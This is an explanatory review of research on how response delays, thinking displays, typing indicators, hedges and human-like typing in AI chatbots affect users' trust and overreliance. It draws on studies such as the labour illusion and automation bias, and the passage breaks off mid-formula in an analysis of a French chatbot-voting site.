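# How users' impressions of AI effort and hesitation shape trust and overreliance

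## What effort cues are and how overreliance is measured

People judge an AI assistant's answer partly by how much work seems to have gone into it. An effort cue is anything a user can take as a sign of how much work the system did, such as a delay, a progress display or visible reasoning. A hesitation cue is anything a user can take as a sign of doubt, such as a pause, an "um" or a visible reversal. Designers can add or remove most of these cues without changing the answer's content.

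Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether a landlord may keep a deposit to cover ordinary wear and tear, and three versions of the chatbot return the same paragraph. The first shows the whole paragraph at once. The second shows nothing for nine seconds before the words begin to appear. The third opens a small pane headed "Thinking" and shows a line or two about what the system is trying to do before giving the paragraph. The advice is identical, but there is evidence that users respond to such versions differently. Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, found that people who waited two seconds rated a chatbot's answers as less thoughtful and less useful than people who waited nine. Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues (2026), in *Watching AI Think*, showed a thinking pane for five seconds before each reply to a personal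 problem, and participants who got no pane described the chatbot as less warm and as making little effort. The cleanest comparison comes from Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Worth the Wait*, who studied a French government website where visitors vote between two anonymous chatbots. Among votes that picked a winner, stored answers won 57% when visitors watched the text unfold, but the identical answers won only 29% when the whole text appeared at once.

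Four groups cover most of the cues that matter here:

- Timing includes the time to first word, which is the interval between sending a prompt and seeing the answer begin, as well as the pace of the text after that and any pauses within it.
- Waiting displays fill the interval: typing dots, a spinner, a status line, or a pane like the one Cox and colleagues used, which held short statements of the chatbot's intentions and no working-out.
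- Visible reasoning is text that looks like the working-out itself, in full or in summary.
- Worded or spoken doubt covers "um", "wait, actually" and hedges. A hedge is a word or phrase that weakens a claim, such as "probably" or "I'm not sure, but".

The groups of cues don't correspond neatly to the distinction between effort and hesitation. For example, a nine-second silence is a timing cue, but a user may interpret it as hard work, doubt or a bad connection.

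### What happens during a wait

A language model writes its answer in tokens, pieces of text about the length of a short word. It computes each token from the prompt and everything it has written so far, so a long answer takes longer than a short one. Most chatbots use streaming, showing the answer piece by piece as the model writes it. A reasoning model is trained to write intermediate text, called a reasoning trace, before its final answer. The user waits while the model writes the trace, which some systems display. According to *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026), DeepSeek R1 exposes its trace, while OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show what seems to be a reasoning summary, a shortened version made for users.

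With a reasoning model, a longer wait often reflects more computation, but waits can have other causes. When many people use a service at once, requests queue and every answer slows down, whatever its difficulty. Experimenters also add delays deliberately. Tan and colleagues' software held each reply back for an assigned two, nine or twenty seconds and then released it at 25 tokens a second, so the twenty-second group waited longer even though the model had done no extra work. Fast replies can be misleading too, because a service can cache earlier answers and return one almost instantly when somebody repeats a question. The French voting site did this at random from March 2026. Its instant replies had taken just as much computation as the streamed ones, but the model had generated them earlier for another visitor.

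Even when a wait consists entirely of computation, its length may not indicate whether the answer is right. Researchers usually test this with the AUROC, the probability that a signal ranks a random wrong answer as more doubtful than a random right one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

### Trust and reliance

Trust is a user's attitude towards a system, and researchers usually measure it with ratings. Reliance is what the user does with the system's answer, such as following it. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See that much of the later work builds on, treats trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. The review describes a sequence in which beliefs about the machine shape this attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to action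 if circumstances allow. Circumstances often prevent that action. An operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to switch it on, or may find that switching it on isn't worth the effort. People also sometimes rely on a tool they distrust because they are tired or in a hurry. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) lists saving time and reducing workload among the factors besides trust that shape reliance.

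Overreliance is accepting wrong answers, and underreliance is rejecting right ones. Lee and See give an example of each from earlier automation. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in after the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of their potential benefit. Ibrahim and colleagues extend the idea of overreliance to language models with the example of a programmer who accepts suggested code with a security hole despite knowing enough to catch it. They also reasonably count delegating a decision that one ought not to delegate, but this is much harder to score because there may be no right answer to compare with.

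### Automation bias

Automation bias, the best-studied form of overreliance, got its name in aviation. It is the tendency to follow an automated system's output instead of checking for oneself. In *Automation bias*, a 1998 study of pilots in cockpits with computerised displays, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues divided the mistakes it causes into two types. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the automated aid failed to report it. In a commission error, a person follows the aid's instruction without verifying it, or even against other evidence.

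Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, describes an experiment that shows how large these errors can be. Eighty undergraduates flew simulated flights on a computer, keeping a symbol on a moving target while they watched four gauges and a map. Half of them had an aid that announced events and recommended responses. They knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges were always accurate. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events, and students who had it missed an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 for students without it. On six other events, the aid recommended something that the instruments contradicted. Students followed these recommendations an average of 3.92 times out of six, and all but one student followed at least one.

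The students in this experiment estimated the aid's reliability at about 82%, when it was actually 94%, yet they still followed it when an instrument they knew to be perfect disagreed. A researcher who only surveyed their opinions would have concluded that they trusted the aid too little and missed their overreliance on it. The aid was still worth having despite the new kind of error it caused, because the group with it gave 88.67 correct responses out of 100, compared with 83.68 for the group without it.

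Skitka's research programme later used scenarios set in a car and a nuclear power plant, and other researchers found automation bias well beyond the undergraduates tested in the laboratory. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed this literature in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* and concluded that automation bias affects experts as well as novices and teams as well as individuals, that training and instructions cannot prevent it, and that attention plays a central part. If that holds for chatbots, a printed reminder that AI makes mistakes is unlikely to help much by itself. This is one reason for the interest in friction, a deliberate slowdown or extra step meant to make the user think before accepting an answer. A delay may give people time to check the answer, but it may also impress them and make checking seem unnecessary.

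The term "commission error" applies easily to chatbots, where it means that the user accepts a wrong answer. Omission errors are harder to see in a conversation because they involve what the answer left out, and most experiments on effort cues don't look for them.

### The acceptance gap

To tell whether a cue helps, an assessor must compare the share of right answers that users accept with the share of wrong answers that they accept. The acceptance gap is the first share minus the second. It is 100 points for a user who accepts every right answer and no wrong ones, and zero for a user who ignores answer quality.

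The table describes an invented assistant that gives 100 answers, 80 right and 20 wrong. It shows what might happen when the assistant gives no cue, when it displays "thinking" before every answer, and when it hedges mainly on its weaker answers. The last row shows a user who accepts every answer. A judgement counts as correct when the user accepts a right answer or rejects a wrong one.

| Condition | Right answers accepted (of 80) | Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | Acceptance gap | Correct judgements (of 100) |
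|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cue | 48 (60%) | 6 (30%) | 30 points | 62 |
| "Thinking" display on every answer | 56 (70%) | 8 (40%) | 30 points | 68 |
| Hedge on weaker answers | 56 (70%) | 3 (15%) | 55 points | 73 |
| User accepts everything | 80 (100%) | 20 (100%) | 0 points | 80 |

The thinking display raises acceptance of both right and wrong answers by ten points, so users accept more answers but are no better at telling right from wrong. The hedge halves acceptance of wrong answers and increases acceptance of right ones.

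The last column shows that the accuracy of final decisions can be a misleading measure of reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on whether people rely on AI advice appropriately, and 16 of them reported this measure. By this measure, the thinking display is an improvement and blind acceptance is best of all, but only because this assistant is usually right. If 20 of its answers were right and 80 were wrong, and acceptance rates stayed the same, correct judgements would fall from 68 without the display to 62 with it, even though the display's effect on users would be identical.

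Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, separate the two effects with signal detection theory, which treats advice-taking as an attempt to tell good advice from bad. *H* is the rate at which people follow right advice, *F* is the rate at which they follow wrong advice, and *z* converts a rate into units of the standard normal curve. Discrimination is *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*). The general readiness to accept advice is *c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)], where a negative value means a leaning towards acceptance. In the invented example, *d′* is 0.78 both with and without the thinking display, while the display moves *c* from 0.14 to −0.14. The acceptance gap and *d′* don't always agree this closely, particularly when one of the rates is near 0% or 100%, but the gap is easier to read and doesn't assume a normal curve.

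Palod and colleagues gave people hard science and mathematics problems with answers from DeepSeek R1, half of them wrong. People who saw only the answer accepted 60.4% of the right ones and 54.2% of the wrong ones. Those who also saw the reasoning trace accepted 75.0% and 54.0%. The paper's abstract describes traces as raising acceptance regardless of correctness, but in these figures the gap between the two rates grew from about 6 points to 21. The estimate is rough, with 25 participants in each group, but it shows why both rates should be calculated before judging a cue's effect.

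Underreliance is sometimes a bigger problem than overreliance. Berger and colleagues pooled ten datasets, on tasks from skin cancer diagnosis to spotting deepfakes, in which the AI was right 77% of the time. When people's own judgement conflicted with the AI's, they adopted its advice in only 34% of cases where it was right and rejected it in 80% of cases where it was wrong. These people had their own answers to defend. Twenty of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed also had participants answer before seeing the advice, which lets researchers distinguish people the AI persuaded from people who already agreed with it. Someone who asks a chatbot about a deposit usually has no prior answer and may be easier to sway.

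### Why a rise in trust is neither good nor bad in itself

Trust and reliance are separate, so a higher trust rating is compatible with any row of the table and may go with better discrimination, worse discrimination or no change. If it goes with the thinking display's pattern, in which users accept eight more right answers and two more wrong ones, users benefit overall only when accepting a wrong answer does less than four times as much harm as rejecting a right one. That is plausible for film recommendations and very implausible for drug doses.

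Lowering trust in general is no safer. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), a study of warnings about health advice from chatbots, cites earlier findings that lower trust may lead people to avoid a system altogether instead of relying on it more selectively. Even users with the right level of trust may accept wrong answers as often as right ones. A model is calibrated when its stated confidence matches its accuracy, so that answers given with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. Lee and See similarly call people's trust well calibrated when it matches what the machine can do. A user who knows that the invented assistant is right 80% of the time, and therefore accepts a random 80% of its answers, is perfectly calibrated in that sense. Out of 100 answers, this user accepts 64 of the 80 right ones and 16 of the 20 wrong ones, so the acceptance gap is zero.

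Records of ordinary use can't establish overreliance either, because they rarely show which answers were right. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) classified users' next replies in 489,283 real exchanges with chatbots. Among replies to a checkable claim or recommendation, 28.7% questioned or disputed the answer. The remaining users may have believed the answer, checked it elsewhere or stopped caring. Votes like those on the French site have a similar limit, since they record which answer people preferred, not whether anyone would have acted on a false one. To measure the acceptance gap, researchers mostly rely on experiments in which they know in advance which answers are wrong.

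## How people interpret a pause

A user who waits nine seconds for an answer about a rental deposit will probably interpret the pause in one of four ways. They may think that the assistant is taking care, that it finds the question difficult or is unsure of the answer, that it is working hard but deserves no credit because the question should be easy for a computer, or that something has gone wrong.

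Users trust a system more when they interpret a pause as care, and usually less when they interpret it as doubt or malfunction. When they see effort but give the system no credit for it, their trust stays about the same. Designers can't directly choose how users interpret a pause, but they can often predict it from how hard users think the task is for the system, how quickly the system usually answers, and what appears on screen during the pause.

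### Effort as a sign of quality

When people interpret a pause as care, they are using the effort heuristic, a rule of thumb for judging a thing's quality by how much work seems to have gone into it. Kruger, Wirtz and colleagues (2004) named it in *The effort heuristic*. They told some participants that a poet had spent 4 hours on a poem and told others 18 hours. The 18-hour group rated the same poem more highly and thought a magazine would pay more for it. In a second experiment, participants compared two paintings and tended to prefer whichever one they believed had taken 26 hours instead of 4. Self-described art experts relied on the hours about as much as novices did.

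The third experiment is the most relevant to chatbots. Participants rated a piece of medieval armour that had supposedly taken a blacksmith either 15 or 110 hours, and the hours affected their ratings more when the photograph was blurred. People seem to rely on effort when they can't easily judge the thing itself, and someone who asks a chatbot a legal question usually can't easily judge the answer.

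The effort heuristic does not hold consistently. According to FORRT's entry on *The effort heuristic* in its public atlas of replications, *"The Effort Heuristic" Revisited* (Ziano, Yeung and colleagues, 2023) reproduced the result of the painting experiment but not that of the poem experiment, and a revised second attempt at the poem gave a mixed outcome. The inference people draw from effort also depends on what they already believe about how good work is made. *Of great art and untalented artists* (Cho and Schwarz, 2008) prompted some participants to think that good art takes effort and others to think that it takes talent, and this changed what they inferred from the artist's effort. By the same logic, a pause should count in an assistant's favour only with users who think that a good answer to their question takes work.

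### The labour illusion

Users can't see most of the work software does, so they have little effort to reward. Buell and Norton (2011), in *The Labor Illusion*, tested whether people would value a website more if it showed its work. They built a mock travel site and had 266 people search for the same trip. Some got their results at once. The rest waited 10 to 60 seconds and saw either a progress bar alone or one with a changing list of the sites supposedly being searched and the fares found. Everyone then saw the same flights at the same prices. On a seven-point scale of perceived value, people who saw the list averaged 5.36, compared with 4.96 for those who saw only the bar. Ratings were higher with the list at every length of wait, although they generally fell as the waits grew longer.

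The display could even make people prefer the slower service. In the next experiment, 118 people used two rival sites, one instant and one slow, and said which they would choose. When the slow site displayed its work, 62% chose it after a 30-second wait and 63% after a 60-second wait. When it showed only a progress bar, 42% chose it after 30 seconds and 23% after 60 seconds.

Buell and Norton call this effect the labour illusion because the appearance of work is enough to produce it. They also tested the appearance of work separately from its amount. Some participants read a list of about 100 sites that the service was going to search, then waited 30 seconds with only a progress bar. On average, they guessed that it had searched 53 sites, while people who had watched the search guessed 28. Yet those who had watched valued the service more, rating it 5.13 compared with 4.49. People who waited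 with neither the list nor the display rated it 3.82, well below the 4.76 for instant results with no list.

In another experiment, with 116 participants, the service searched either 3 sites or 36 in the same 30 seconds. Participants noticed the difference, but it had no detectable effect on how they valued the service. The display raised that value from 4.46 to 4.89. The amount of work may still matter, because when the researchers analyzed the two versions separately, the display's benefit was clear with 36 sites but too small to confirm with 3.

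People who saw the display rated the site as having made more effort for them. Those who perceived more effort felt more grateful, and those who felt more grateful valued the service more, which may also explain why the display worked. Gratitude for effort is a plausible reason to prefer one travel site to another, but a poor reason to believe a factual claim. The experiments measured value and preference, not whether people accepted false information.

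Visible effort can also lower users' ratings of a service when the result is poor. On a mock dating site, 280 people received a "perfect match" with the same profile and a compatibility score of 96.4%, but with either an attractive or an unattractive photograph. With an attractive match, people who had watched a 15-second search valued the service at 4.06, compared with 3.34 for instant results, a difference just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. With an unattractive match, the visible search lowered the rating to 2.47, compared with 3.24 for instant results. People could see at a glance that the search had produced a disappointing match, but an AI assistant's wrong paragraph about tenancy law can look just like a right one. Visible effort would therefore probably count in the assistant's favour until the user discovered the mistake.

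The benefits of the display started to decline after about 30 seconds on the travel site and 15 seconds on the dating site. Buell and Norton suspect the difference came from users' experience with real sites, since travel sites search other companies' databases and dating sites search only their own. They thought Google's users, who were used to results in a fraction of a second, were very unlikely to be happy waiting 30 seconds. A wait much longer than people expect from a system is also the most likely to look like a malfunction.

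### The right amount of thought

People do not always think better of a decision that took more effort, even when a person made it. In *Thought Calibration*, Kupor, Tormala and colleagues (2014) asked 116 undergraduates to read about Ted, who was choosing between two microwaves. In the easy version, the microwaves differed only in colour. In the difficult version, they also differed in several features that were hard to compare. Ted chose the same microwave either after looking briefly for 30 seconds or after studying them carefully for nearly 10 minutes. When the choice was difficult, participants thought he had decided better if he had taken his time. When it was easy, they tended to favour the quick decision, but the difference was not statistically significant. The amount they would pay for the microwave he chose followed a similar pattern.

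A second study removed any mention of time. Its 101 participants read about Steve, a blackjack player who asks for another card after thinking about it either a lot or very little. In one version his cards add up to 5, so no card can take him over the limit of 21 and he has nothing to weigh up. In the other they add up to 15, and another card may lose him the game. Participants were more willing to follow his future advice if he had thought hard about the 15 or barely thought about the 5, and this time both differences were clear. Their ratings of whether he had done the right amount of thinking statistically accounted for much of the effect on their willingness to follow his advice.

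These results concern people watching other people. Observers took a long pause as a sign of care when the decision was hard, but of poor judgement when it was easy. To apply this to a machine, a designer needs to know which tasks users think are hard for machines.

### Slow people and slow algorithms

In *Slow response times undermine trust in algorithmic (but not human) predictions*, Efendić, van de Calseyde and Evans (2020) report seven studies with 1,928 participants. They found that people thought better of a slow prediction than a fast one if it came from a person, but worse of it if it came from an algorithm. They focused mainly on forecasting formulas and statistical models, and their work predates the wide use of chatbots built on language models.

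In the first study, participants imagined being university admissions officers who had to consult either a colleague or a statistical algorithm called StatCast about each applicant's chances of success. They read six cases. The prediction came "immediately" in three and "after a long pause" in the other three, with some variation in the wording. Participants rated the accuracy of each prediction. Later studies changed the task, the wording or the outcome.

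The table gives the effect of slowness in each study as *d*z, the average difference in ratings divided by the standard deviation of those differences. A positive number means people rated slow predictions more highly.

| Study | Participants | Task | Human predictions | Algorithmic predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 304 | Students' success | +0.25 | −0.11 |
| 2 | 302 | Product sales | +0.15 | −0.14 |
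| 3 | 486 | Product sales, with questions about effort and difficulty | +0.85 | −0.14 |
| 4a | 100 | Students' success, easy or difficult | +0.67 | No clear effect |
| 4b | 100 | Employees' absence, easy or difficult | +0.43 | No clear effect |
| 5 | 236 | Football results | Not tested | −0.26 |
| 6 | 200 | Product sales, with the option of asking a colleague | Not tested | 0.20 more inclined to ask a colleague |
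| 7 | 200 | Football results, with a cash bonus | Not tested | −0.39 |

Slowness mostly lowered ratings of algorithms by less than it raised ratings of people. In Study 3, it raised the perceived accuracy of a colleague's prediction from 3.34 to 4.85 on a seven-point scale and lowered that of an algorithm's prediction from 4.91 to 4.69.

The penalty for slow predictions grew as people saw more of them, however. Participants in Study 5 saw 12 football predictions that were either all fast or all slow. On the first prediction, the average rating was 4.77 in the fast group and 4.33 in the slow group. By the twelfth, the fast group's average was almost unchanged at 4.74, but the slow group's had fallen to 3.96. Study 6 indicates that slow predictions hurt people's view of the algorithm, while fast ones did not improve it. A separate group of 50 people, who heard nothing about response times,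 were about as inclined to replace the algorithm's prediction with a colleague's as people who saw fast predictions.

Study 7 measured reliance as well as opinion. Participants saw real predictions for 12 upcoming football matches, each with a stated response time of roughly 1 to 3 seconds or 11 to 13 seconds, and picked three to bet on. Each correct pick earned them five pence. Fast predictions made up 63.5% of the 600 picks. The share was higher among Americans (67.6%) than among Britons (59.3%), who knew the league better. Efendić and colleagues had assigned the speeds at random, so favouring fast predictions couldn't have improved people's chances on average.

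### Why slow algorithms lost trust

Efendić and colleagues attribute the contrast to perceived difficulty. In Study 3, 81% of participants who answered about people said that predicting sales was difficult for a person, while 79% of those who answered about algorithms said that it was easy for an algorithm. Participants took slowness as a sign of greater effort in both cases. The more effort they perceived from a person, the more accurate they thought the prediction was, but for algorithms, perceived effort was unrelated to perceived accuracy.

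But if people merely gave algorithms no credit for effort, slow algorithms would not have been rated lower than fast ones. Efendić and colleagues accept that effort doesn't explain the lower ratings. They suggest that people may take slowness as a sign of bugs, which they left for others to test. People may also take slowness as a sign of doubt. Efendić and colleagues describe earlier work by Critcher, Inbar and Pizarro, who found that people judged someone who kept a lost wallet less harshly if the decision had been slow, apparently because slowness suggested inner conflict. Efendić and colleagues reject doubt as the main interpretation in their own studies because participants preferred slow human predictions. That argument works for human predictions but not for the algorithm's, which were rated lower when they were slow, as we would expect if people took slowness as doubt.

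In Study 4, Efendić et al. tested the difficulty explanation by telling participants how hard each prediction was. Easy predictions drew on nine or ten pieces of information, and very difficult ones on only one or two. When predictions were difficult, participants rated slow ones as more accurate than fast ones in both versions of the study. When predictions were easy, they rated slow ones as less accurate in one version and no different in the other. The researchers found no sign that this pattern differed between predictions made by colleagues and those made by algorithms.

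This is the best evidence that perceived difficulty changes the meaning of a pause, but difficulty doesn't seem to explain the whole difference between colleagues and algorithms. Slowness still helped colleagues more, even though participants had read the same statements about difficulty for both. Each version had only 100 participants, about half of whom rated an algorithm, so the study gives only a rough estimate of how a pause affects trust in a machine doing a hard task. It also made predictions difficult by withholding information, which extra thinking time can't replace. More time could plausibly help with a different kind of difficulty, such as working through a complicated contract.

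### A laboratory result in the other direction

In a later laboratory experiment, 116 students showed less algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice, when an AI adviser took longer to respond. The students could earn money, and the result held both for tasks that called for fast, intuitive thinking and for tasks that called for slow deliberation. The subject of the task also made a difference when students were thinking fast. Park and colleagues had earlier reported that people also rated a slow algorithm as more accurate.

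The result on intuitive tasks may be compatible with the difficulty explanation, even though that explanation predicts that users will penalise a machine for being slow at something easy. The experiment varied the kind of thinking the students did, and a task that is intuitive for a person may seem hard for a computer. Efendić and colleagues give the example of image recognition, which people found easy and algorithms found hard. They predicted that slowness would help an algorithm on such tasks but didn't test this. The form of the delay may also matter, because their participants mostly read descriptions of response times, and reading about a long pause may not feel the same as waiting through one.

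Even their own evidence is mixed. In a supplementary study, participants who learned that the adviser had average expertise rated slow predictions from both people and algorithms as more accurate. The safest conclusion is that people have no fixed dislike of slow machines and that their reaction depends on what they believe about the machine and the task.

### Predicting the reading for a language model

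If the difficulty explanation is right, a delay should increase trust when users think the task is hard for the machine, and reduce it or have no effect when they think the task is easy. Designers could test this by keeping the question, the answer and the delay the same and changing only what users believe. They could tell one group that the assistant looks up answers of this kind in a table, and another that it has to reconcile several conflicting rules. The delay should increase trust more in the second group. Asking users afterwards whether the assistant had seemed careful, unsure or broken would show how they interpreted the delay. Some of the answers should be wrong, so that the test also measures the acceptance gap.

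Language models probably fit the "hard task" half of the prediction better than StatCast did. People who judged a sales forecast may have pictured a quick calculation. People now ask chatbots to interpret a lease, find a bug in a program or write a eulogy, and many have seen them do this well. If these tasks seem to require thought, a pause before the answer should look like care. Consistent with this, Tan and colleagues found that chatbot answers seemed less thoughtful after two seconds than after nine. But a user may follow one of these requests by asking the same chatbot to convert pounds to euros, and the same nine-second pause would then be hard to explain as anything but a fault.

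None of these experiments measured how difficult people think various tasks are for a language model, so designers will have to ask their own users. Efendić and colleagues needed only one question, which asked participants to fill a blank with "easy" or "difficult". Users' answers may change as they watch a model routinely handle hard problems. They may start to regard those problems as easy for it, and a pause would then no longer improve their impression of its answer. Ratings of the slow football algorithm fell over 12 predictions, which is a reason to distrust any test of a delay that gives each user only one answer.

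Users can misjudge how hard a question is for a model. If the model pauses on a difficult question that looks trivial, a user may suspect a fault even though the extra computation is useful. The same pause on a legal question that looks hard may seem careful even when the answer is wrong.

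## Choosing how long an answer takes and how it appears

A designer can control how long the user waits for the first word, what appears on screen during the wait, and whether the text appears gradually or all at once, but not how hard the question looks to the user. In the studies so far, a few extra seconds before the first word slightly improved people's opinion of the answer, and showing something during the wait mostly made the wait more bearable. The way the text appears had a much larger effect. Researchers discovered this because a French website accidentally changed how its text appeared.

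### The delay before the first word

To test delay by itself, Tan and colleagues recruited 240 American adults who used AI assistants at least once a month. Each completed three tasks with GPT-4o, then the default model in the free version of ChatGPT. About half got creation tasks: devising a slogan, thinking of activities for distracted pupils and filling in the missing middle of an article. The rest got advice tasks, such as helping a colleague who couldn't concentrate at home or weighing a promotion against a new job offer. Each participant was assigned a wait of 2, 9 or 20 seconds before the first word of every reply, during which they saw only a pulsing cursor.

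The researchers chose two seconds as a practical minimum because language models rarely begin to answer in under a second. Nine seconds is just under the limit of about ten seconds after which users' attention is likely to drift, according to older usability guidelines. A reasoning model may well take twenty seconds.

On a seven-point scale, participants gave the answers an average thoughtfulness rating of 5.76 after a 2-second wait, 6.09 after 9 seconds and 6.11 after 20 seconds. Ratings were clearly higher after the two longer waits, with no real difference between those two. Usefulness rose from 6.19 at 2 seconds to 6.44 at 9 seconds. The detailed results support a gain in usefulness only for the 9-second wait, although the paper's abstract reports one for both longer waits. All these gains are small, roughly 0.3 standard deviations.

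Average trust ratings ranged from 5.80 to 6.19 across the groups, with no reliable difference between short and long waits. Delay also had no detectable effect on how clear or relevant the answers seemed, whether they met expectations, or how demanding people found the work. The sample was large enough to detect a medium-sized effect, but a small effect on trust may have gone undetected. Still, the experiment offers no evidence that designers can increase trust by slowing an assistant down.

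According to the software's logs, people sent about as many prompts after long waits as after short ones, and copied text from the answers about as often. The kind of task mattered more. People sent an average of 6.20 prompts for creation tasks and 5.14 for advice tasks. Hardly anyone edited an earlier prompt or asked for a new version of an answer, whatever the delay.

If delays help only when a task looks hard for the machine, we might expect their effect to vary between tasks. The effect was about the same for creation and advice tasks, but this is a weak test because both seem to require thought. A stronger test would have included a task that looks trivial for a computer.

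### How people explained the delay

About 27% of participants noticed a delay at 2 seconds, 66% at 9 seconds and 82% at 20 seconds. Tan and colleagues asked the 140 people who noticed a delay how it affected them. Most often, they said it made little or no difference (63 people). Another 43 took the delay as a sign that the AI was thinking or processing, so some of them expected a better answer. One person in the 20-second group assumed that such a detailed answer took a while to produce.

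About 14% of participants instead suspected a technical problem, most often after 20-second waits and on advice tasks. One wondered "if my internet cut off". About 7% found the delay frustrating or disruptive. The average thoughtfulness rating at 20 seconds may therefore combine ratings from people who were impressed and people who suspected a fault, which would explain why it was no higher than at 9 seconds.

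Twelve people, seven of them in the 20-second group, reported changing how they used the assistant, for example by putting more into each message to avoid another wait. A pause may give people time to think about the task, but only five people, all in the 9-second group, mentioned using it to plan their next question or reread the instructions.

These participants were probably more patient than ordinary users because they were paid and had no deadline. The shortest wait was two seconds, so the experiment didn't test how people judge an answer that appears instantly.

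### Typing indicators and status lines

Most assistants show more than a cursor while the user waits. Early chatbot research often tried to make chatbots feel human, and one of the simplest ways was a typing indicator, such as animated dots that suggest somebody is writing a reply. An early online experiment tested two indicator designs and found, in preliminary results, that a graphical one increased social presence, the feeling of dealing with another person, but only among people who were new to chatbots.

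Chen and colleagues report that in a 2022 laboratory experiment by Gnewuch and colleagues, delaying a chatbot's reply had opposing effects on social presence and on people's intentions to use the chatbot, and that novices reacted differently from experienced users. Many people now use chatbots daily, so effects that depended on novelty have probably weakened.

*From Seconds to Sentiments* (Kim, Shams and Kim, 2025) reports two scenario-based experiments on how customers react to slow chatbots. In the first, a longer delay made customers less satisfied, but a typing indicator reduced this effect, apparently by increasing social presence. In the second, customers responded best to a moderate delay when the chatbot also offered emotional support. The typing indicator made slow replies less irritating, but that doesn't mean customers had more reason to believe them.

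A status line describes a pause as useful work, so users do not have to guess what a silent cursor means. Tan and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which displaying "Analyzing your request..." during a pause increased perceived transparency and trust. Their own participants saw no such line, which may be one reason why delay alone did not change trust.

### Thinking gestures in virtual agents

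People tolerate much less silence in spoken conversation. In *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents*, Maslych, Hmaiti and colleagues (2025) cite research suggesting that a reply starts to feel unnaturally late after about two seconds, and that a silence longer than four seconds can signal a breakdown in the conversation. They had 54 people talk in virtual reality to nine characters, such as a hotel receptionist, whose replies came from a language model. Each character took 1.5, 4 or 6.5 seconds to respond. During the wait, it stood idle, displayed a loading icon with a processing sound, or made a thinking gesture and said something like "Hmm, let's see".

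Participants found characters that stood idle for 6.5 seconds before answering less competent and less engaging than those that stood idle for 1.5 seconds, and were less willing to talk to them again. A thinking gesture and "hmm" made waits of 4 and 6.5 seconds feel shorter, but did not reliably improve perceived competence or any other impression. A loading icon had no reliable effect on any measure. Even so, 35 of the 54 participants said they would prefer the gesture and "hmm" in future applications, while 12 chose the icon and 7 chose nothing.

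A smaller experiment had similar results. For *Behavioral and Symbolic Fillers as Delay Mitigation for Embodied Conversational Agents*, Gonzales, Kalamkar and colleagues (2025) had 24 people conduct job interviews with four virtual candidates, who took 2, 4 or 8 seconds to answer. One candidate sat idle during the wait, and another made thinking gestures and sometimes said "hmm". The other two had progress bars, one on a visitor's badge and one in a thought bubble. Participants rated how appropriate the response time was, giving an average of 5.83 out of 7 for the candidate who made thinking gestures and between 4.04 and 4.46 for the other three.

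Ratings of intelligence and competence did not differ significantly between the virtual candidate with thinking gestures and the idle one, but 24 participants are too few to rule out an effect. When asked how likely they would be to hire each candidate, participants gave an average rating of 5.38 to the one with thinking gestures and 4.33 to the idle one.

The progress bars drew participants' eyes away from the candidate's face, and the thought bubble made the candidate seem less human than no display did. But some people liked the reassurance that the program was still running, and several were unsure whether the idle candidate had registered their question. This is a good reason to show something during a wait, even if it doesn't make the answer more convincing, because users who can tell that the system has received their question are less likely to mistake ordinary processing for a fault.

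### Human-like typing

After the wait for an answer, some chatbots are designed to type it as a person would. For *Beyond Words*, Zhou and Hu (2024) built three versions of a GPT-3.5 chatbot. The first typed quickly and smoothly, the second typed slowly with irregular pauses, and the third paused and also deleted, inserted and replaced words as it typed. Participants chatted about their hobbies with all three, without knowing whether they were talking to people or machines.

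Participants rated the version that only hesitated as the least human-like, at 1.7 out of 5, compared with 2.5 for the smooth version and 2.9 for the one that also edited itself. Six people liked the self-editing version best, three preferred the smooth one and two preferred the hesitant one. Some described the hesitant version as robotic, and one found the visible corrections a little creepy. But only 11 of the 20 people recruited provided usable data, and none of the differences between the versions was statistically significant. Participants also complained about repetitive or irrelevant replies, so it's hard to know how much they were reacting to the typing. The experiment is useful for generating ideas but not for choosing between the versions.

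Most worryingly, the software chose letters, words or sentences at random, then deleted them, added to them or swapped in a synonym. These edits were unrelated to mistakes in the answer or to the model's uncertainty. Yet participants liked the self-editing because they took it as a sign of intelligence and of an ability to correct errors. A user who sees a chatbot replace a word may reasonably infer that it has checked its work, even when the edit is random.

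### An accidental experiment with instant answers

On the French voting site compar:IA, visitors see two models' answers side by side and choose between them. They learn the models' names only after giving feedback. The site's designers had expected faster answers to seem more fluent or reliable.

The site began reusing stored answers in March 2026 to save money. When a visitor opened with a question that the same model had recently answered, the software chose at random whether to request a fresh answer or replay a stored one word for word. The developers wanted replays to look like ordinary streaming, so the software split each stored answer into pieces, about fifteen for a longer one, and was supposed to pause for 0.2 seconds after each. However, the server cut a pause short whenever the other model produced some text. A typical replay finished in 0.3 seconds, compared with 4.3 seconds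 for a typical fresh answer to the same set of questions. Visitors usually saw one column fill almost instantly while the other was still filling.

Because the draw was random, Chen and colleagues could treat the fault as an experiment. They identified 11,699 answers that the site could have replayed between March and May 2026, and it replayed 65% of them. For a given model and question, whether an answer was a replay was unrelated to who asked or when, and the replays were almost the same length as the fresh answers.

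Their main analysis used the 1,005 votes that picked a winner. It estimated the chance that the left-hand answer won as

*P*(left wins) = *β*(*R*left − *R*right) + adjustments,

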